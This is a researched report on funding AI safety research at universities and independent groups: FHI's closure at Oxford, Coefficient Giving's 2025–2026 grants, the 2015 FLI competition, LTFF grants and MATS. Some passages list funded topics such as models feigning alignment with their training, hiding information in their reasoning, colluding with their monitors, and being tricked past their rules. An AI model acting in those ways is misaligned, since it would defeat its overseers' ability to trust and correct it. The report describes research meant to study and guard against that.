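Open Philanthropy soon became the most important funder. The table shows its main grants.

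| Award date | Amount | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $1,995,425 | Unspecified | Reserves and new hires |
| July 2018 | $12,250,810 | Three years | AI, biosecurity and a training program |
| Unspecified | $1,586,224 | Unspecified | Research Scholars Programme |
| Unspecified | $939,263 | Unspecified | New doctoral positions |
| 2021 | $3,121,861 | Two years | Programs for early-career researchers |
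| November 2021 | $400,000 | Unspecified | Administration |

These grants total about $20.3 million, almost as much as CHAI received. According to an EA Forum page, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given FHI nearly $250,000 by July 2022, so FHI, like CHAI, had no other EA donor of comparable size.

The 2018 award was the largest donation the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* gives its full value as up to £13,428,434, with part of the money conditional on successful hiring. This condition protected Open Philanthropy from paying for posts that stayed empty. The grant would help FHI recruit for a training program led by the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt and keep researchers working on biosecurity and AI governance. It would also fully fund up to eight graduate students, according to the Oxford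 Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute*.

### The dispute with the Faculty of Philosophy

FHI reached about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic, by which time it was larger than the faculty it belonged to. Most of its researchers were not philosophers. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told the journalist Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the faculty valued heavily cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world."

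FHI's staff wanted to hire quickly, work with companies and hold conferences without waiting for the university at every step. They joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford," equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

The Faculty had its own complaints. FHI's employees used Gmail instead of the university's email system and traveled without risk assessments. Once they forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a guest, and the Faculty had to pay the monthly charges. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote that during his time the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative." According to several former employees, relations worsened after Chris Timpson became chair of the Faculty in 2018. Timpson declined an interview and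 the university gave Ough only a general statement, so nearly all the detailed evidence comes from people who worked at FHI.

In 2020, the Faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money, with occasional exceptions. A large part of the 2018 grant went unspent, which Sandberg blames on the freeze and the Faculty's limited capacity to process appointments. The amounts in a grant database can therefore overstate how much long-term research a funder has paid for.

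The freeze did particular damage because of how FHI employed people. Oxford made dismissal almost impossible, so FHI usually offered contracts of two or three years and extended only about 30 percent of them. This let it take a chance on unusual candidates, but it also had to keep hiring. A three-year contract signed just before the freeze would have run out in 2023. If FHI could not replace the people who left, it would lose most of its staff within a few years, even if it still had funding.

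A COVID-19 forecasting project also failed to expand despite an offer of philanthropic funding. Jan Kulveit, the researcher who had led it, wanted it to cover the whole world, but FHI found it too difficult to get the grant through the university, partly because the project needed outside software engineers.

### From the freeze to the closure

At FHI's request, Open Philanthropy asked Oxford's vice-chancellor, the head of the university, to give the institute more autonomy. Former staff told Ough that the appeal was not well received. Open Philanthropy also paid $400,000 toward FHI's administration through an outside charity, Effective Ventures Foundation UK. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — Administrative and Operational Support* dates the grant to November 2021. CHAI had used an outside body in a similar way, but such a body can't approve university appointments.

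FHI's largest team, which studied AI governance, left Oxford in 2021 to escape the Faculty's restrictions. Cotton-Barratt resigned that August. In a letter to Bostrom, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. The letter reached the Faculty against Cotton-Barratt's wishes, and Bostrom later said it had set FHI back administratively by about a year. By June 2022, the institute had shrunk to its 2017 size.

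In January 2023, Bostrom published an apology for a racist email he had written in 1996, because he had learned that a critic was about to release it. The university suspended him while it investigated and barred him from contacting his colleagues. His staff told Ough that the university would not discuss FHI's future with them, because it considered this a matter for the director. In August the university concluded that Bostrom did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere.

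To save the institute, FHI's senior researchers considered appointing a chief executive to handle management, joining one of Oxford's colleges, leaving the university or transferring to the Faculty of Physics, but none of these happened. In late 2023, the Faculty of Philosophy announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher there, learned of the closure from an IT worker.

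Bostrom said that the university cited a lack of administrative capacity and denied that the email had played a part. Oxford has not contradicted him, but it has said very little publicly. It told Ough only that it regularly considers the best structures for research and had decided to close FHI "after such consideration." In Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a spokesperson called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers. The headline quotes Émile Torres, a philosopher who considers FHI's ideas dangerous.

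The scandal cannot have caused the freeze, which began more than two years earlier, but it probably made a rescue less likely. In a statement on its closure, quoted by 404 Media, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the Faculty. Sandberg accepted part of the blame, writing that FHI had not put enough effort into university politics to build a stable relationship. The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional research group in the same Faculty, was still open in November 2024, which suggests that FHI's behavior mattered as well as the Faculty's rules.

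### What survived the institute

The governance team became the Centre for the Governance of AI, an independent nonprofit, and is probably FHI's most important successor. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant had helped pay for the team at Oxford, and the 2018 award was partly for retaining and attracting its staff. Helen Toner, one of CSET's founders, had been affiliated with the team while she studied Chinese AI in Beijing.

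Other FHI researchers continued the work elsewhere. Toby Ord now studies AI governance at the Oxford Martin School. After working at FHI, Jan Leike helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, and later led alignment research at OpenAI and joined Anthropic. Owain Evans and two of FHI's research scholars helped create a widely used test of whether language models give truthful answers. Katja Grace, with Evans and others, began a project at FHI that grew into AI Impacts, which surveys experts about the future of AI.

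Some of FHI's ideas also remained in use. One is the information hazard, meaning true information that can cause harm when it spreads. Another is the unilateralist's curse, in which several people can each take a risky action alone, and the one who most overestimates its benefits may go ahead even when the others would not.

Open Philanthropy deserves only part of the credit for these results. *Superintelligence* came out three years before Open Philanthropy's first general grant to FHI, and Martin, Amlin and private donors had paid for most of the early work. Open Philanthropy deserves more credit for the governance team's growth and the training of young researchers between 2018 and 2021. Those researchers kept their skills when FHI closed, but the institute could no longer train new ones, which was much of the purpose of a permanent center.

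### What the host university controls

A donor can promise a center five years of funding, but the university employs the center's staff. The hosts at Georgetown and Oxford decided whom their centers could hire, how long those people could stay and whether the centers would continue to exist, and they used this power very differently.

Georgetown let CSET hire more than 50 people in under three years. It also kept Buchanan on its payroll while he worked at the White House, so he did not have to give up his post. At Oxford, FHI needed the Faculty of Philosophy's approval even for appointments that had little to do with philosophy, and found it nearly impossible to hire senior candidates from other disciplines.

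CSET also suited its host better than FHI did. The School of Foreign Service trains diplomats and officials, and CSET supplied them with research and sent its own staff into government. Joel Hellman, the school's dean, said in 2021 that the center had helped the school fulfill its historic mission. Most philosophers at Oxford gained little from a larger FHI, which brought them extra administration and research they didn't particularly admire.

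Leadership also mattered. CSET has had three heads in seven years. When it appointed the latest, Toner, as interim executive director in September 2025, Hellman publicly welcomed her. FHI had the same director for 19 years, and by all accounts he spent little time on relations with the Faculty. When Oxford suspended him, nobody else could negotiate for the institute.

It is too early, though, to conclude that CSET is permanently safe at Georgetown. CSET is seven years old, while FHI was about 15 when its freeze began. Georgetown has not yet had to decide what to do with a center that it finds troublesome or that has lost its main donor.

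Open Philanthropy had little power over Oxford once the dispute became serious. A funder's usual threat is to withhold future grants, which means little to a host that has already banned fundraising. Open Philanthropy would have had more influence before the 2018 award, when it could have asked Oxford to agree on hiring procedures and on what would happen to the staff in a dispute. It could also have paid for more administrators inside the Faculty, since a shortage of them was one cause of the delays.

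A center can remove the problem by leaving its university, but it then loses the prestige and academic posts that were reasons for joining. FHI's staff were reluctant to lose the Oxford name. The governance team left in 2021, three years before the institute closed, and continued its work as an independent organization.

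## University grants made in expectation of short timelines, 2025–2026

By 2026, Coefficient Giving thought transformative AI might be only a few years away, and it was helping to start research groups independent of universities, like the governance team after it left Oxford. It also kept funding professors, though often for two or three years at a time instead of the five it had given CHAI.

### A funder in a hurry

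The head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking explained the change in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Many experts had come to think that transformative AI could arrive "within the next few years." The writer's own timelines had shortened too, largely because AI capabilities had progressed rapidly, AI could carry out programming tasks by itself, and AI companies' revenue had grown. The writer gave no date or probability, and thought most of the organization's work would still be worth doing if transformative AI came late.

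Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. As late as March, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. He thought staff might spend their time creating organizations that could absorb more money later.

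Coefficient Giving hurried partly because of short timelines, but also because it expected an influx of new donors and wanted groups to be ready for them. Organizations need time to hire and plan, so it considered money more valuable to them immediately than two years later. This second reason applies equally to a university center, and it holds even if timelines turn out to be long.

Staff also made decisions faster by shortening their investigations and requiring active approval from only one person besides the main investigator for a typical grant. From 2018 to 2024, Claire Zabel ran the team that funds efforts to bring people into work on catastrophic risks. In 2025, she started a team to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. According to Coefficient Giving's *Claire Zabel*, the team finds and carries out projects that she thinks would be especially helpful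 in that case.

Coefficient Giving's other AI teams still hedged across different timelines. In a May 2026 hiring post, however, it wrote that its AI teams had put more effort into creating new grantees as timelines shortened. Staff would identify a gap, recruit a founder and help that person start quickly. They had closed one call for proposals to make time for this. The projects they wanted included a scorecard for AI companies, specialist auditors and better tools for monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. A small nonprofit could probably produce any of these before a new university center graduated its first student.

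The largest AI grants named in Coefficient Giving's 2026 statement fit this approach, and none was for a university center. Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving, received $160 million, nearly 29 times CHAI's founding award. Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, was to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, was to receive $68 million over three.

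### The 2025 call for technical research

Professors could seek funding much more easily in early 2025, when Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research, including from newcomers to the subject. It planned to spend about $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough, according to its *A Call for AI Safety Research*. Grants could range from small, quick payments for access to commercial models to enough money to start a research organization.

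Applicants to Open Philanthropy in 2025 first had to submit 300 words by 15 April. The funder listed 21 research areas in five categories, including ways of tricking models into breaking their rules, tests of whether a model is only pretending to accept its training, and the possibility that models hide information in their written reasoning. In 2017, Percy Liang had first received $25,000 for time to work on a proposal, whereas a professor in 2025 could find out whether the funder was interested after an afternoon's writing.

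Berger credited the call with helping to raise the year's technical safety giving to $157 million across more than 200 grants, so the average grant was below $785,000. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published how much of that total went to academics or came from the call, and university announcements give only a partial picture. Ohio State University's *Event Recap* (2026) reports that its faculty were awarded more than $800,000 by the funder. The faculty were studying how AI systems fail in unfamiliar situations, how agents behave in unintended ways, and whether language models might collude with the systems that monitor them.

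Open Philanthropy funded some academics through FAR AI, giving it $12 million for a grant program open to academics and independent researchers, according to FAR AI's *Grantmaking*. One grant went to Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley for research on explaining the decisions of systems that play chess or Go better than people. FAR AI considered only researchers nominated by trusted experts, because it had little capacity to evaluate others. Its founder, Adam Gleave, had also trained at Berkeley, at CHAI.

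Berger also gave a reason for the call that has little to do with timelines. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety when the field lacked both people and a clear idea of what to do. It mostly paid for training programs and young research centers and left them free to explore. By early 2025, better AI systems had made safety experiments more practical. Staff concluded that the field now had enough useful approaches but lacked the money and people to pursue them.

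This could shorten grants even if nobody had changed their mind about when transformative AI will arrive. A laboratory that wants to test a monitoring method on an existing model may need two years, while CHAI's founders may have needed longer because they were still working out how to state their problem.

### Professors' awards beside CHAI's

The table compares CHAI's founding award with four later university awards.

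| Date | Recipient | Amount | Term | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | CHAI, UC Berkeley | $5,555,550 | Five years | $1,111,000 |
| December 2024 | Christian Tarsney and Brad Knox, UT Austin | $885,000 | Two years | $443,000 |
| May 2025 | Scott Aaronson, UT Austin | $1,650,000 | Three years | $550,000 |
| May 2025 | Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory, UC Berkeley | $2,587,634 | Three years | $863,000 |
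| December 2025 | Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi, Waterloo and Carleton | $412,500 | Two years | $206,000 |

The six earlier laboratory grants, to Liang, Bengio and others, are a fairer comparison than CHAI, which was a center with eight professors. Those six lasted three and a half years on average, while the four recent ones averaged two and a half. A one-year decline is plausible, but four grants are too few to establish a trend.

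The first award to the University of Texas at Austin came before Open Philanthropy set out in 2025 to prepare for short timelines, so the new urgency may have had no influence on it. It was a gift for both research and field-building, according to Longterm Wiki's *University of Texas at Austin — AI Safety Research*. If Tarsney, a philosopher, and Knox, a computer scientist, persuade students to take up AI safety, most of those students' work will come after the grant's two years are over.

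The award to Poupart and Ganapathi is a better example of a grant for quick results. They are studying software that coordinates several AI agents on a complex task, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). An insurer, for example, might want agents to assess applications, answer customers and approve claims, but one of them could invent a fact or reveal a private record. The team will collect examples of safe and unsafe behavior, train a system to learn rules from them, and use those rules to adjust the coordinating software. The researchers hope to catch dangers that nobody has written down, such as a harmless-looking request that would expose private information.

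The two professors planned to do this with their PhD students and a postdoctoral researcher, which suits a two-year term. A new student recruited with the grant would have started in autumn 2026 and been little more than a year into the degree when the money ran out. A two-year award mainly pays for people already at the university, which brings results sooner but adds few new researchers.

Aaronson's award shows that Open Philanthropy was still willing to fund basic theory in 2025. Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin — Research on AI Safety* describes research that combines AI safety with computational complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require. A theorem might become useful within months or only after 20 years, and the grant's three-year term is little help in predicting which.

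Maksym Andriushchenko, who was a student when Open Philanthropy gave him a fellowship in 2022, now leads a research group at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany. He later received $1 million from the same funder to study the safety of AI agents and better ways of testing models, according to the ELLIS Institute's *Coefficient Giving*. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, so the grant came at least three and a half years after the fellowship. He would probably have become a researcher without the fellowship, but Coefficient Giving could fund his group in 2025 or 2026 only because somebody had spent years training him.

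### Why an award might last two years

Open Philanthropy gave Aaronson and Steinhardt three-year grants in May 2025, so it did not limit all professors to two years. Typical terms may have differed between calls. Grants under Coefficient Giving's call on AI governance, which was open to academics until January 2026, typically ran for one or two years at $200,000 to $2 million a year. These figures come from *Request for Proposals: AI Governance*, an AI-written summary on an effective altruism website, so they deserve some caution. The summary also mentions possible renewal or expansion for successful projects.

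On those terms, a two-year award works as a trial period. The funder gets evidence about a professor before committing more, and both can change direction if AI development does. Coefficient Giving's hiring post supports this reading, since it lists renewals as one of the main kinds of grant and says staff especially want to expand the most successful grantees.

A trial grant is less useful to a professor if the funder's staff don't have time to evaluate it. One commenter on the hiring post doubted that Coefficient Giving was short of staff, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes millions of dollars using temporary reviewers who work for a month or two. A Coefficient Giving employee replied that some successful grantees were waiting for a renewal or expansion that staff could not investigate soon. Shorter grants add to this backlog because they require more decisions. Six years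 of support takes three decisions with two-year awards and two with three-year awards.

Shorter grants take more staff time than longer ones, and Coefficient Giving presumably accepts the extra work because it values the chance to reconsider its funding. This matters more when AI is changing quickly, since a research question that seems important in 2026 may be solved or irrelevant by 2028.

Short timelines also reduce the value of late results, as the formula *V* × *S(L)* shows. If a funder sees an even chance of transformative AI within five years, with the same risk in each year, a result that takes two years keeps 76 percent of its value, while one that takes ten keeps 25 percent. Under the lowest forecast Holden Karnofsky gave in 2016, the ten-year result would keep 95 percent. The discount depends on when results arrive, though, so cutting a professor's award from five years to two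 doesn't reduce it unless the results also arrive sooner.

The Waterloo and Carleton award looks like a bet on a short project. The gift to Tarsney and Knox makes more sense as a trial, because few people would expect to build a field in two years. The gift ends around December 2026, and if they ask for more, Coefficient Giving's decision will be an early sign of whether it still wants to build up AI safety at universities where the subject is new.

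### An institute without a university

Coefficient Giving acted fastest for Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto. He won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and immediately announced he was joining OpenAI. In September he instead announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), with an initial $10 million from Coefficient Giving. Staff had approved the grant 12 days after their first conversation about it. By contrast, Open Philanthropy had talked with Stuart Russell several times before 2016 about funding his work.

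Jackson says in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* ("I am afraid for our safety") that Tsimerman founded MAISI with Andrew Critch of CHAI. The nonprofit is recruiting dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science, physics and other subjects, and is seeking more donors. Critch had already helped launch CHAI and BERI, which let CHAI hire and buy things outside the university. MAISI is not attached to a university. It will open in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI companies and safety groups work.

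*Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) describes a plan for up to 30 mathematics professors to spend a semester working with the people who build the most advanced models. They will look for precise ways to measure AI's risks. Tsimerman wants to know, for example, how to use the enormous list of numbers inside a neural network to work out what it has learned and how it makes decisions.

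In other respects MAISI resembles a mathematics department. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* mentions seminars, working groups and guest lectures. The founders plan to skip peer review when it would delay them, and publish lecture notes or blog posts instead. Their first full research semester begins in January 2027, four months after the announcement. By contrast, CHAI had to wait a year after its first award for the first doctoral student recruited with the money.

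MAISI has no host university that could freeze its hiring, as Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy did to the Future of Humanity Institute. But it also doesn't yet have what a university gives a center: permanent posts, students and the means to continue after a grant ends. Coefficient Giving called the $10 million grant "initial" and gave no term, so this may be another trial. If it is and the funding ends, the visiting professors can go back to their own universities, but the institute's own staff would have no university jobs to return to.

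Twelve days is little time to examine a new institution. Tsimerman's medal is excellent evidence of mathematical ability, and in 2025 he had co-written a paper on the ways AI might kill nearly everyone. A funder can't learn much from either about whether he can run an institute or whether his kind of mathematics will make AI safer. Critch's experience reduces the risk of poor management. The risk that the mathematics won't help would have remained after a year of investigation, so a long delay might have achieved little.

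The grant also shows that the speed of a funding decision reveals little about how long useful results will take. Coefficient Giving approved the money in under two weeks, but the theoretical research it funds can easily take many years to become useful. The founders are trying to shorten the wait by starting with trained mathematicians, though they can't plan when a theorem will be proved.

### Academics under a short deadline

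Tsimerman has argued for mathematicians more than for universities. He told Be Giant that nobody yet has the right ideas for making superintelligence safe, and that mathematicians are used to working without knowing the answer. If he is right, a professor who has spent 20 years on hard theoretical problems can be useful immediately, even if a new PhD student cannot.

Tsimerman's own choices are less encouraging for universities. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reports that in July he called a machine learning laboratory the best place for him to work on AI safety. Two months later he preferred an independent institute. He had also stopped supervising graduate students whose work did not involve AI, because he was unsure what would become of mathematics, according to Globes' *כוכב המתמטיקה שחושש מבינה מלאכותית אך הצטרף ל־OpenAI* (2026). He expects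 AI to be clearly better than people at solving mathematical problems within a few years.

That forecast is also a problem for MAISI. If AI soon does most of the proving, human mathematicians' own proofs will matter for only a short time. They may do more good by deciding what a proof of safety would have to show, so that people can later give AI systems a well-posed problem. Vladimir Nesov's defense of unfinished research relies on the same idea, which would apply equally to a theorist who stays at a university.

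Universities have a stronger case as employers of experienced researchers than as places to train new ones. Professors can turn to a new subject without leaving their jobs, and can bring their existing students with them. Open Philanthropy relied on this in its 2025 call for proposals, where it wrote that many researchers had moved into safety over the previous few years. MAISI also relies on it. Few mathematicians would leave a permanent post for an institute with one initial grant, but many could take a semester away. They still need an employer for the rest of the year, which for most will be a university.

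Academics can also study AI companies' products without working for the companies. Andriushchenko's evaluations are meant to show the public what advanced models can do, and readers may trust them more because he does not sell the models. But professors usually have less computing power than the companies and see less of their unreleased systems. MAISI plans to reduce this problem by cooperating with OpenAI and other laboratories. A university group could do the same, though any group that depends on a company for access may find it harder to criticize that company.

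By spring 2026, a professor with a technical proposal may have found it easier to apply to a funder other than Coefficient Giving. At the Ohio State event in March, a university official told faculty that two Coefficient Giving programs accepted applications at any time, one for building capacity in the field and one for people changing careers. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, was meanwhile inviting proposals for research on understanding and controlling the risks of advanced AI, with the largest awards reaching $5 million or more. It also offered $300,000 to $1 million for work on detecting deception in language models.

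Coefficient Giving had not abandoned calls for technical research proposals, however. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement for trainee grantmakers, lists helping to write future calls and helping to found new organizations as possible tasks. Professors will therefore be competing with the new organizations for the same staff's time.

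## Shorter grants and what became of them

In 2015, a year before Open Philanthropy funded CHAI, Stuart Russell won a much smaller grant for the same line of research from the Future of Life Institute. The institute, then run entirely by volunteers, held the first formal grant competition for AI safety that year. The competition is the closest comparison for the long academic grants because it funded similar people, and in a few cases the same people, for three years or less. There is also some evidence on two quicker kinds of funding: the Long-Term Future Fund's small grants to individuals, and MATS, a training program of about twelve weeks.

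### A competition with three years of money

Elon Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute after its conference on AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Nearly 300 teams applied for a share and 37 won, according to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. At that point the institute planned to award about $7 million. Its later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million, so some teams may have received less than it first recommended.

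The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom at Oxford for a new center on AI policy. The other 36 averaged about $140,000 or $150,000, depending on which total is right.

Most of the projects lasted several years, largely because of Musk's payment schedule. The institute had to spend his gift evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Applicants could ask for one, two or three years of support, and each short project the institute chose would use up early money and leave later money unspent. Open Philanthropy, which added $1,186,000, looked for short projects that could run longer, and many of the applicants it approached agreed to extend them. A three-year term in this competition is therefore poor evidence that the research needed three years.

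The institute issued its three-year awards as consecutive one-year grants, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). Some recipients said this made it harder to plan their work, hire people and get their universities to approve the plans. Many of the three-year projects had only about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost.

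The small budgets were partly deliberate. The organizers told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, and several applicants told Open Philanthropy they were thinking of withdrawing. These applicants stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets contributed to this, and that the lost proposals might help explain why the winners included so little work on deep learning. This was unlucky, because deep learning became the basis of nearly all the systems that safety researchers now worry about.

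### Russell's first year

Russell's award was $342,727, about a sixteenth of what Open Philanthropy gave CHAI the following summer. By September 2016, roughly a year after most of the projects began, his work under the grant included three papers, 19 talks and a graduate course called "Human-Compatible AI," according to *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (Kumar 2016). About 20 PhD students from several disciplines and five undergraduates took the course, and they kept meeting weekly afterward.

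One of the three papers introduced the assistance game, and Kumar also describes the off-switch research, which had just been announced. The theory CHAI is best known for therefore first appeared within a year, under a short grant.

Russell and his students had the idea for assistance games before the institute chose them, and the award helped them work it out. His proposal already promised "a cooperative, game-theoretic extension of inverse reinforcement learning," which fairly describes an assistance game. The grant therefore doesn't show that one year is enough to invent a theory. CHAI's early results also came quickly because its researchers already had the ideas when its funding began.

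The course is in some ways the more surprising result, because even without a center, Russell had started teaching newcomers and giving them a reason to keep meeting. This was much of what Open Philanthropy hoped a center would do. On this budget, though, he couldn't admit those students himself and support them until they graduated.

Russell's list also shows the trouble with counting papers. One of the three is about Monte Carlo tree search, a method of planning by simulating possible futures. The paper fits the proposal, since the project included work on how machines should reason when time is short, but most readers probably would not consider it AI safety research.

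### The other 36 projects

By the end of 2016, the teams had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organized or taken part in 87 workshops, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017). The institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) lists another 33 papers for 2017, and 118 conferences and workshops. If the counts don't overlap, that makes 76 papers, or one for every $85,000 to $92,000 awarded. That figure is only a rough guide to activity, because it leaves out everything that appeared after 2017, when many teams still had a year of funding left, and includes money for conferences and teaching that nobody expected to produce papers.

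Open Philanthropy also tried to judge the quality of the work. In April 2017 its program officer, Daniel Dewey, sorted most of the projects into groups. The table assumes that each project belongs to at most one group.

| Open Philanthropy's view in 2017 | Projects |
|---|---|
| Particularly likely to help the field grow | 4 |
| Good enough that it might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened otherwise | 9 |
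| Policy and strategy projects that it would probably not have funded | 6 |
| Work by people in effective altruism who would probably have done something similar anyway | 8 |
| Rationality training that it later funded separately | 2 |
| No published judgment | 8 |

On this reading, 13 of the 37 projects (35 percent) clearly impressed the largest funder in the field. But Dewey had little confidence in the ratings because he had not examined the projects in depth. He had also helped the institute run the competition, so he was partly judging his own work, and the institute's staff read the review before publication. The review leaves most projects unnamed to protect their leaders' reputations, so outsiders cannot check the ratings.

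Open Philanthropy separately assessed the eight or so projects that would not have been funded without its money. Based on the recipients' own first-year reports, it judged that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Such reports can show that a team did roughly what it had promised, but not that the work was useful. Open Philanthropy had said from the start that it did not expect to know with confidence whether the projects were succeeding.

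In the review, staff also reported growing concern about proposals that mention safety but continue research the team would have done anyway. Any funder of professors runs this risk, including Open Philanthropy, but it is probably worst with small awards, because $60,000 a year is enough reason to reword an application but seldom enough to abandon a research program that already works.

The competition may have had effects beyond the projects it funded. An official at the National Science Foundation contacted Russell, partly because of an open letter the institute had published, and Russell argued for including language like the institute's in one of the agency's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy's staff also thought the publicity might have influenced a military research program on AI systems that explain their decisions, though they had no specific evidence of this. If the $7 million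 competition made government agencies even slightly more interested in the subject, that could matter more than the 76 papers.

### Whether the recipients stayed

No one appears to have published a systematic follow-up of the 37 teams. In its next competition, in 2018, the Future of Life Institute awarded $2 million to ten projects on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. Its *2018 Annual Report* (2019) lists two project leaders who had also won in 2015, Owain Evans and Stefano Ermon. The absence of the others is weak evidence about what became of them, because 181 teams had applied for the ten grants.

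Ermon, a computer scientist at Stanford, proposed a project in 2015 on guarantees for systems that reason under uncertainty, a respectable topic he might well have pursued without the grant. His 2018 project was on value alignment, using a multi-agent version of inverse reinforcement learning. He had moved closer to the field's main concerns, at least in what he proposed, as the institute wanted mainstream professors to do.

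Evans had been committed to the subject from the start, as had several other winners who later became prominent in it. Paul Christiano won an award to study systems that do what a human operator would have done if consulted, and then went to OpenAI, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. A $49,310 grant from the institute was to fund another year of Grace's project, AI Impacts, which then consisted of one part-time researcher (Grace 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*). The project still existed a decade later. Owen Cotton-Barratt's award was for a model of how the field should divide its resources between AI that comes early and AI that comes late. He proposed that direct safety work is better if advanced AI is close, while theory and building up the field are better if it is far off.

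These are good results for the money, and Grace's must be among the best bargains in the field. But the institute did not persuade any of these people to care about AI safety. A fair test of the competition would measure how many of the professors who were new to the subject, as Ermon seems to have been, still worked on it after the last installment in 2018, but nobody has traced their careers.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's small grants

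In spring 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund awarded $875,150 to 21 grantees, an average of about $42,000 each, according to the fund's *April 2019* (2019). The round was larger than planned because an unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived after applications had closed, and the fund reopened them for two weeks.

Two years later, in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere (2021) tried to find out what had become of the grants from this round and the one before it. He graded 23 of the 28 grants, leaving out five, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

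| Sempere's grade | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

By these figures, 11 of the 23 grants (48 percent) met or exceeded expectations, and they account for 41 percent of the money. Sempere puts the success rate lower, at 30 to 40 percent. He may have included the five ungraded grants in the total, which would lower the rate to 39 percent of grants and 33 percent of the money.

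The six grants with very little information matter more than this discrepancy. They received over a third of the money, and Sempere could not tell whether their recipients had produced nothing or had just not put their work online. At first he was inclined to count missing information as failure, but after following up on some of the grants, he found that several had led to work that was unpublished or hard to find. The success rate is 65 percent among the 17 grants he could assess. Including the other six, it would be 48 percent if they all failed and 74 percent if they all succeeded.

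Sempere's method was deliberately quick. He searched Google and two discussion forums for each recipient, and in most cases contacted nobody. He graded results against expectations, which he had to reconstruct from the fund's explanations, and he found some of those opaque. A modest project that met expectations therefore gets a better grade than an ambitious one that fell a little short, even if the ambitious one did more good.

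He published his reasoning for only two of the 23 grants he graded. He shared the rest privately with members of the fund, some of whom found it at least somewhat useful. He thought a public verdict could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk and failed, particularly if the verdict was wrong. This was considerate, but it means readers have to take the other 21 grades on trust.

One of the published cases is a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His videos had been getting about 20,000 views each, and the nine he made in the two years after the grant averaged 107,000. Sempere put the cost at about seven cents a view and rated the grant more successful than expected. He added that its value probably depends on whether the videos lead viewers to become researchers or donors, which he could not measure.

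The other case is a $50,000 grant to Kocherga, a community center in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. Its organizer, Vyacheslav Matyuhin, told Sempere that the grant had kept it open until 2020. It then became financially independent, moved online, and was running 8 to 12 events a week. Sempere judged that the grant had been as successful as expected, although he thought the argument for its impact was much the same as three years earlier. Success here meant that the organization had survived. As this grant shows, the fund did not only support AI safety, so the 48 percent isn't a success rate for short safety grants.

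Sempere found the overall result a little disappointing, though he acknowledged that it might be about right for a fund that deliberately takes risks. He also found that people did much better when they had already done the kind of work they applied to do. That favors funding people who have already proved themselves in unpaid work, which is safer but excludes anyone who can't afford to work for free. He warned that the fund had changed considerably by 2021, so his results may be a poor guide to its later grants.

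### Twelve weeks at MATS

MATS pays people to do safety research under an experienced mentor for about three months. For summer 2026 it offered a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals and a research manager. Some fellows then continue into an extension. Over four years the program had trained 446 people, who had helped write more than 150 papers, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*.

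The same recruiting notice states that about 80 percent of alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and that about 10 percent have co-founded AI safety startups, including Apollo Research, Timaeus and Simplex. A later notice from MATS applies both figures only to alumni who graduated before 2025, a smaller group that has had more time to find jobs. Two or three founders often share one organization, so the number of organizations must be lower than the number of founders.

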